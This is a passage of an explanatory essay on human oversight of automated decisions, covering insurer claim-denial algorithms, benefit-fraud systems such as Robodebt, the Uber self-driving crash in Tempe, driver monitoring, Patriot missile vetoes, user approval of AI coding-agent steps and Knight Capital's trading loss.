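According to internal documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about five years of full-time work at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to pay routine claims faster, and pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anybody care. But the patient still gets the bill. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous former employees, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, defended it on the record and said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

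None of this is a legal finding. Maryland's insurance regulator said only that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. Cigna members sued in California in 2023, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members.

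### A forecast of when the patient should leave

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, which gives them a reason to limit expensive care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published by the advocacy site HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

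The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the forecast in place of doctors' decisions, which UnitedHealth denies. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

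No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that it broke that promise. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. The order expressly leaves open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

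The case then moved slowly towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. The same U.S. District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the prices it files with regulators (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The class decision was still to come in October.

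InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. This is the most important allegation for someone designing a review, because such a target would undermine the review even if a doctor read every file. For a patient with a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average, staff could approve a longer stay for one patient only by shortening another's.

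### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It concerns prior authorisation, where the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation.

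One tool shortened each review by six to ten minutes, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. Meeting minutes on a second tool recorded faster handling and more denials. The explanation given was that the original reviewers had missed evidence. This may be correct, since a tool that finds real reasons to refuse would also raise the denial rate. Another group at UnitedHealthcare explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its weakest denials early, or to deny care to people who are unlikely to appeal.

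The report does not establish that software caused the increase. It calls the figures troubling whether they resulted from technology or human discretion, and it found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. UnitedHealth replied that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this kind of care. Humana and CVS also disputed the report's accuracy.

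### What an appeal rate can and cannot show

The often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If the appeals were decided correctly, 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. We know nothing about the other 99,800, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

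If a share *a* of denials is appealed and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of wrongful denials lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). Better figures are available for Medicare Advantage as a whole. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers all requests. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities.

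| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The share of all denials that are wrong is probably well below the reversal rate on appeal, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But some patients with a good case are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

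Even the lower limits are based on the assumption that a successful appeal means a wrongful denial. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the first request may have lacked a document the patient supplied later. Medicare Advantage insurers also have to send every denial they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, which may make them more willing to overturn denials.

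UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its nursing facility denials that were appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that the inspector general had disregarded missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. If missing documents explain most reversals, the insurer could ask for them before denying a claim.

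Only a random sample of denials can show how many are wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had coding experts and doctors review 250 denials drawn at random from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. It estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Its earlier report, *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), found that insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed. The two figures come from different years, but the gap shows how misleading it can be to read a reversal rate as an error rate.

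According to Pandya, co-author of a legal commentary, AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small" because it led to concerns about only 33 of 247 denials. But a random sample of 247 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way, so the true share was probably between 9% and 18%. The sample's age is a bigger limitation, and so is its breadth, which keeps it from giving a reliable rate for a single insurer or kind of care.

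The inspector general also sampled denied requests for payment for care that patients had already received, and found that 18% met the rules. Most of these mistaken denials in the sample came from human error in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, or from faults in the insurer's system.

### When the claimant has to prove the computer wrong

A wrong decision by a benefits agency can leave someone in debt. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's statements did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud and made to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

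The state later re-examined about 63,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It reversed 85% of those made by computer alone and 44% of those involving staff. Because these percentages come from a re-examination, they are much closer to true error rates than reversal rates on appeal would be. The lower rate may mean that staff prevented some false findings, or that they handled different cases. Either way, staff involvement was poor protection if almost half of the resulting findings were wrong.

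Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income from tax records. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses his job and truthfully reports no earnings for the next six months. Averaging gives him A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so he appears to have concealed A$13,000 while receiving benefits. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt, the agency told recipients to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and used the average if they did not. The scheme wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into Robodebt called it "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

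In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for officials to check manually. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had a high score. Parents had to prove their childcare costs, and until 2019 officials and courts read the law as requiring repayment of the whole allowance even if only a small part was unproven. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

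| Case | Did a person review it? | What could that person see? | Who had to prove their case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | In just over a third of the fraud findings | The mismatch, and the claimant's answers if there were any | The claimant |
| Robodebt | Often not before the debt was raised | Annual income and reported earnings, but often no payslips | The recipient |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, if the model selected the application | The file, but not the reason for the score | The parent |

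The burden of proof decides what happens when the reviewer has too little evidence. In all three cases, a missing reply or document counted against the person, so the office could be wrong even if its staff had read everything correctly. The better housing benefit screen puts that burden on the office by telling reviewers to keep paying and ask if unsure. But careful review can't fully make up for a bad rule. Under the Dutch rule, a careful official who found one missing receipt would still have reclaimed the full allowance.

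### Signs of a rubber stamp

An auditor who suspects rubber-stamping can look for four signs, each of which has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Record to ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds per case | Times of opening and signing | The claims are duplicates |
| One signature for many cases | Log of signatures | The same clerical fault affects the whole batch |
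| The reviewer never opens the file | Access log for medical records | The plan excludes the treatment for everybody |
| A target tied to the algorithm | Scorecards, bonus rules, disciplinary records | Managers use it only to test the forecast |

None of these explanations would fit a doctor who signs thousands of different denials on medical grounds without opening a record. A long time per case is weaker evidence of real review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. If a sample of denial letters never mentions any fact that appears only in the patients' records, the reviewers probably aren't using the records. Seeded cases, which have known right answers, are a more direct test.

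### What the law now asks of the doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software in medical reviews but does not let it deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. This is more demanding than the state's law on dismissals, which accepts the system's own data as corroboration. SB 1120 also covers algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer can't avoid the law by using a fixed list instead of AI. A doctor who signed batches of denials without reading them would break the law, but it sets no minimum review time to prevent a doctor from only glancing at each file. It also doesn't reach employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely shields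 from state insurance rules.

Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. A physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but must reassess the patient before ending coverage and may not rely on the prediction alone. Using nH Predict in the way the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did would now break this rule.

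Other states have followed with different wording. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical denial personally and exercise independent judgment. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which could be read to cover a tool that only recommends one. Maryland has adopted limits similar to California's and requires insurers to report on their use of AI.

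The evidence published in 2026 gives little reason to think the federal rules are enough. The inspector general's nursing facility figures come from June 2024, five months after the rules took effect, and insurers still reversed 95% of appealed denials. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of standard requests, according to KFF, but that figure covers all kinds of care. Neither figure shows whether the share of wrongful denials has changed since 2019. To find out, the inspector general would have to repeat its random sample.

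Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has brought prior authorisation for selected services to traditional Medicare in six states. Private companies use AI to screen the requests. Only a licensed clinician may recommend a refusal, providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and CMS can audit the companies. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so the clinicians work for a business that gains from refusals. Early in the year, Becker's *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* reported that CMS was still assessing whether the programme was viable. To learn whether the safeguards work, CMS would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody resubmitted or appealed, because counts of refusals and response times will not show this.

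## Supervising a vehicle that drives itself, and who is blamed when it crashes

An insurer can give its doctors more time to review each claim, but a person supervising a moving car has only seconds to catch an error. If she misses it, someone may die before anyone can appeal. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. The courts punished only the driver, although Uber had removed several safeguards that might have prevented the crash.

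### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Controls steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions, and asks for help when it needs it | The car, but the driver must be ready to take over |
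| 4 | Drives under set conditions, and can stop safely without help | The car |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | The car |

The biggest change for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 she must notice problems herself, even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3 she may look away, but must respond when the car signals her to take over.

The levels describe what the developer designed the system to do, so they don't determine what a person does during testing. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the Uber car as Level 3, but it was arguably Level 4, since Uber was developing it to drive certain routes without help. Either way, the safety driver had to watch the road constantly, as a driver does at Level 2.

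A safety driver is a paid employee whom the company can train, schedule and observe. The ordinary driver of an assisted car has the same duty to watch but may have had no training, and nobody limits her hours. A remote assistant works from an office and responds when a driverless car requests guidance, for example on whether to drive around a blocked lane. The assistant usually can't brake in an emergency, so the car must be able to handle one by itself.

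### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

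| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What the software did | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Judged her to be outside the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed she was standing still | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Assumed she was still, or moving along the next lane | Down |
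| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed she was still, then moving along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |

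The software detected Herzberg early but could not predict her path. Each time it classified her as a different type of object, it discarded her earlier positions and with them the evidence that she was crossing. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, which was too late for a useful warning. The driver turned the wheel 0.02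 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car was still 243 feet away when it came out of a curve, and at the braking force police measured there, it could have stopped from 44 mph in about 70 feet. But the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

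Video service records showed that the driver's phone had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). If that is right, she was distracted by her job, which put Herzberg in just as much danger as watching television would have.

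### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but an independent British test on a closed course also found that the system avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

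Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then cut the crew to one driver, who did both jobs using a simpler tablet, which let Uber run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed a driver watching television.

A camera already pointed at the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video unless somebody reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. Vasquez was not among them, and she received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

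The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors. An attentive driver, the Volvo's braking and perhaps a second employee could each have prevented the crash, so it is hard to justify this ranking on the basis of prevention alone. The NTSB does not assign blame, so the ranking is not a finding of fault, and NTSB reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

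Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In a one-page letter of March 2019, the county attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer blamed Uber for sending her out alone.

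### How well people watch, and how fast they take over

The prosecutor's description is accurate, but people are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives well. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Control-room operators face a similar out-of-the-loop problem, but a vehicle operator may have only two seconds to recover.

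Attention also declines among ordinary drivers. In a small field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers who had used a Volvo's Level 2 system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distracted driving made up 28.7% of the causes given in news reports of crashes involving these vehicles, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. But journalists may look harder for a driver's mistake when the car was partly automated.

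Researchers measure takeover time from the moment the car asks for help until the driver acts. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device and responded faster when the situation was urgent. But an average can't show whether a warning gives the slowest drivers enough time. When Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace in a simulator at 70 mph, some took 1.9 seconds and one took 25.7, long enough for the car to travel half a mile.

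Drivers can take the wheel quickly and still drive poorly. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the manoeuvre worse. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A test that records only when drivers touch the wheel will therefore overestimate how adequate the warning is.

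### What driver monitoring achieves

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These measures would probably have interrupted a driver who looked down 23 times in three minutes.

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In 2018, Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track, with reminders if they looked away or let go of the wheel. The reminders worked, but when the car failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. They had been told about the system's limits, but many seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and a camera cannot detect that expectation.

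Drivers also learn how to satisfy a monitoring system. In an IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, volunteers became quicker at answering its reminders but did other things more often between them. Many cars also monitor drivers poorly. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in 2024, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

US regulators reached a similar view of Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had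 crashed, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to a failed automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the system. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at that person's expense.

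One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less prominence to the plant's poorly designed controls and to managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

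Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

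Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. She objects that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave much less weight to the design and management that had made them likely. Her analysis covers perceptions of blame but not legal liability. Two famous accidents can't show how often blame shifts in this way.

The Tempe crash fits her description only in part. Vasquez had no control over the software, the disabled brakes or the staffing, and the Tempe police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault. But Vasquez controlled where she looked, and she broke a rule she knew. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that, but hard to explain why nobody at Uber faced a criminal penalty for sending out one person, largely unsupervised, as the last safeguard against a known weakness.

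### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018; final version 2020), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested whether people blame the human more than the machine. Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian and rated how much the person and the machine were each to blame, and how much each had caused the death. In the crucial stories, either the person or the machine was driving towards the pedestrian and the other was supposed to intervene, but neither acted. On a scale up to 100, the averages in one of the studies were roughly as follows:

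| Arrangement | Rating of the person | Rating of the car and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives, person stands by | 70 | 60 |
| Person drives, car stands by | 73 | 49 |
| Car drives alone | Some, as a passenger | 76 |

Adding a person on standby reduced the blame on the car and its maker from 76 to 60, although the car made the same mistake. A company may therefore protect its reputation by putting somebody in the driver's seat, even if that person can do little to prevent a crash. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would also blame the car and its maker less, and that manufacturers would have too little reason to fix their systems.

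The results also limit Elish's idea. Participants still put a good deal of blame on the car and its maker. When only one of the two had erred, by swerving into a pedestrian the other would have missed, participants blamed it about as much whether it was the human or the machine. The difference in blame also disappeared in stories where the driver had to choose between killing one person and killing five. So the evidence supports a partial shift of blame when both have failed.

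In the main stories, participants blamed someone who had failed to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to Elish's concern in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, which studied crashes that the driver could not reasonably have avoided. People blamed the driver for these too.

### When the company pays

Companies sometimes take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Elish uses the case as a counterexample because the press and the lawsuits focused on the manufacturer. The technician could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault before the accidents received much publicity.

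Blame also shifts to the company when nobody is in the driver's seat. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company later admitted submitting a false report about the crash.

Cases are harder for a jury when the driver clearly did something wrong. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through the end of the road at about 60 mph, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it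 was not designed for.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, leaving Tesla to appeal. Like the participants in Awad and colleagues' experiment, the jurors blamed the driver more than the car, but the punitive damages brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. One verdict doesn't establish a trend, especially since another jury had cleared Tesla in a fatal Autopilot case in 2023.

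### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

By 2026 the largest American robotaxi operator, Waymo, was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In February it told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars each, the assistants cannot watch the road for every car, and Waymo says they only give advice while the car continues to drive. This division of work is reasonable if the car can stop safely while it waits for an answer, but it would be dangerous if the company relied on an assistant to prevent a collision.

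Tesla began its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. The monitor can stop the car but has no steering wheel or pedals, and so has less control than Vasquez had. They can help if the car gets stuck or a passenger is worried, but they can't reasonably be expected to do what a driver could if a pedestrian steps out.

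### Warning time and responsibility

A designer should compare the time the car gives a person to take over with the time that slow but ordinary drivers need, counting from the moment the person learns of the problem. At Tempe the alarm left 0.2 seconds, while the average takeover takes 2.7 seconds. If the car cannot warn earlier, it has to brake by itself or drive slowly enough to compensate for the late warning. Uber limited its cars to 25 mph when it resumed testing, a speed at which the Volvo could have stopped in about 23 feet instead of 70.

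Even with a longer warning, some drivers won't take over in time. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car begins to stop on its own. Ten seconds would have been enough for most drivers in the experiments but not for the slowest, so the car also needs a safe response when the driver doesn't take over.

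Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't get authorisation for a "self-driving" car that relies on the person behind the wheel to notice hazards. If the car may hand back control, its request must be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and the car must deal safely with a person who does not respond.

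The Act assigns responsibility according to this division of control. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a government-authorised company is responsible instead. She becomes responsible for the driving again when she takes over or the time allowed for the handover runs out. She remains responsible throughout for matters she can control, such as insurance and the car's condition.

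The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how long a handover period the authorities will require or how courts will treat a driver who took over badly just before it ended. The immunity also does not cover drivers of Level 2 cars. They must still watch the road constantly and are responsible for what happens, although the evidence that people are bad at watching the road this way comes largely from these cars.

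## Overseeing decisions too fast or too many to review one by one

The time a person needs to step in matters for other automated systems as well as for cars. Many systems also make more decisions than the available staff could read. Before giving every case to a reviewer, a designer should check two things:

- Time: could a person notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs?
- Volume: are there enough reviewer hours for all the decisions, at the number of minutes each one needs?

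A bank that handles 3,000 loan applications a day has time to review a decision, because it can hold the letter until tomorrow, but it has too many decisions to review them all. At twelve minutes a file, that would take 600 hours a day, or 75 officers doing nothing else. Ten officers can review 400 files a day.

An organisation can sometimes delay decisions or hire more reviewers to allow enough time to review every case. If it can do neither, its staff can instead set limits that stop the system automatically, choose which cases to read, check random samples, or correct mistakes afterwards. Each of these methods misses some kinds of error.

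### Fifteen seconds to veto a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In its automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, has written that operators typically had about 15 seconds to do so.

In March, a Patriot's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew fired. A British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. In April, a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

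An operator can press a button in 15 seconds but can't find out in that time whether the computer is wrong, because the operator sees the computer's own classification and would have to ask another unit where the friendly aircraft are. The time test therefore has to include the time needed to get independent information. If that takes two minutes, a 15-second veto adds almost nothing, and people have to make the important decisions earlier, such as when the battery may operate in automatic mode.

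### Approving an AI agent's every step

AI agents that write software often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are numerous, though time is rarely a problem because the agent can wait for an answer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. As with the override rates in hospitals, we can't tell from this figure whether people were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

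Many users of AI agents stop approving individual steps. Anthropic reported that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. An organisation can plan for this by restricting which files and networks the agent can reach, and requiring approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

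### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers.

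That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so the server kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and while the losses grew, they tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then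 began to malfunction too.

Knight had missed better opportunities to intervene. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the software update could have prevented the loss. A firm makes few software updates and can postpone them, so a person can review each one even when nobody could review each order.

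### Limits that stop the system automatically

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that brokers need controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes. Knight's main tool showed positions only after trades had happened. The firm paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC described as its first enforcement of the rule.

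The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. In an answer titled *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explains that a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision, though it doesn't need one button for everything.

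A kill function can't reverse completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. The stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act has the same weaknesses. The trading regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

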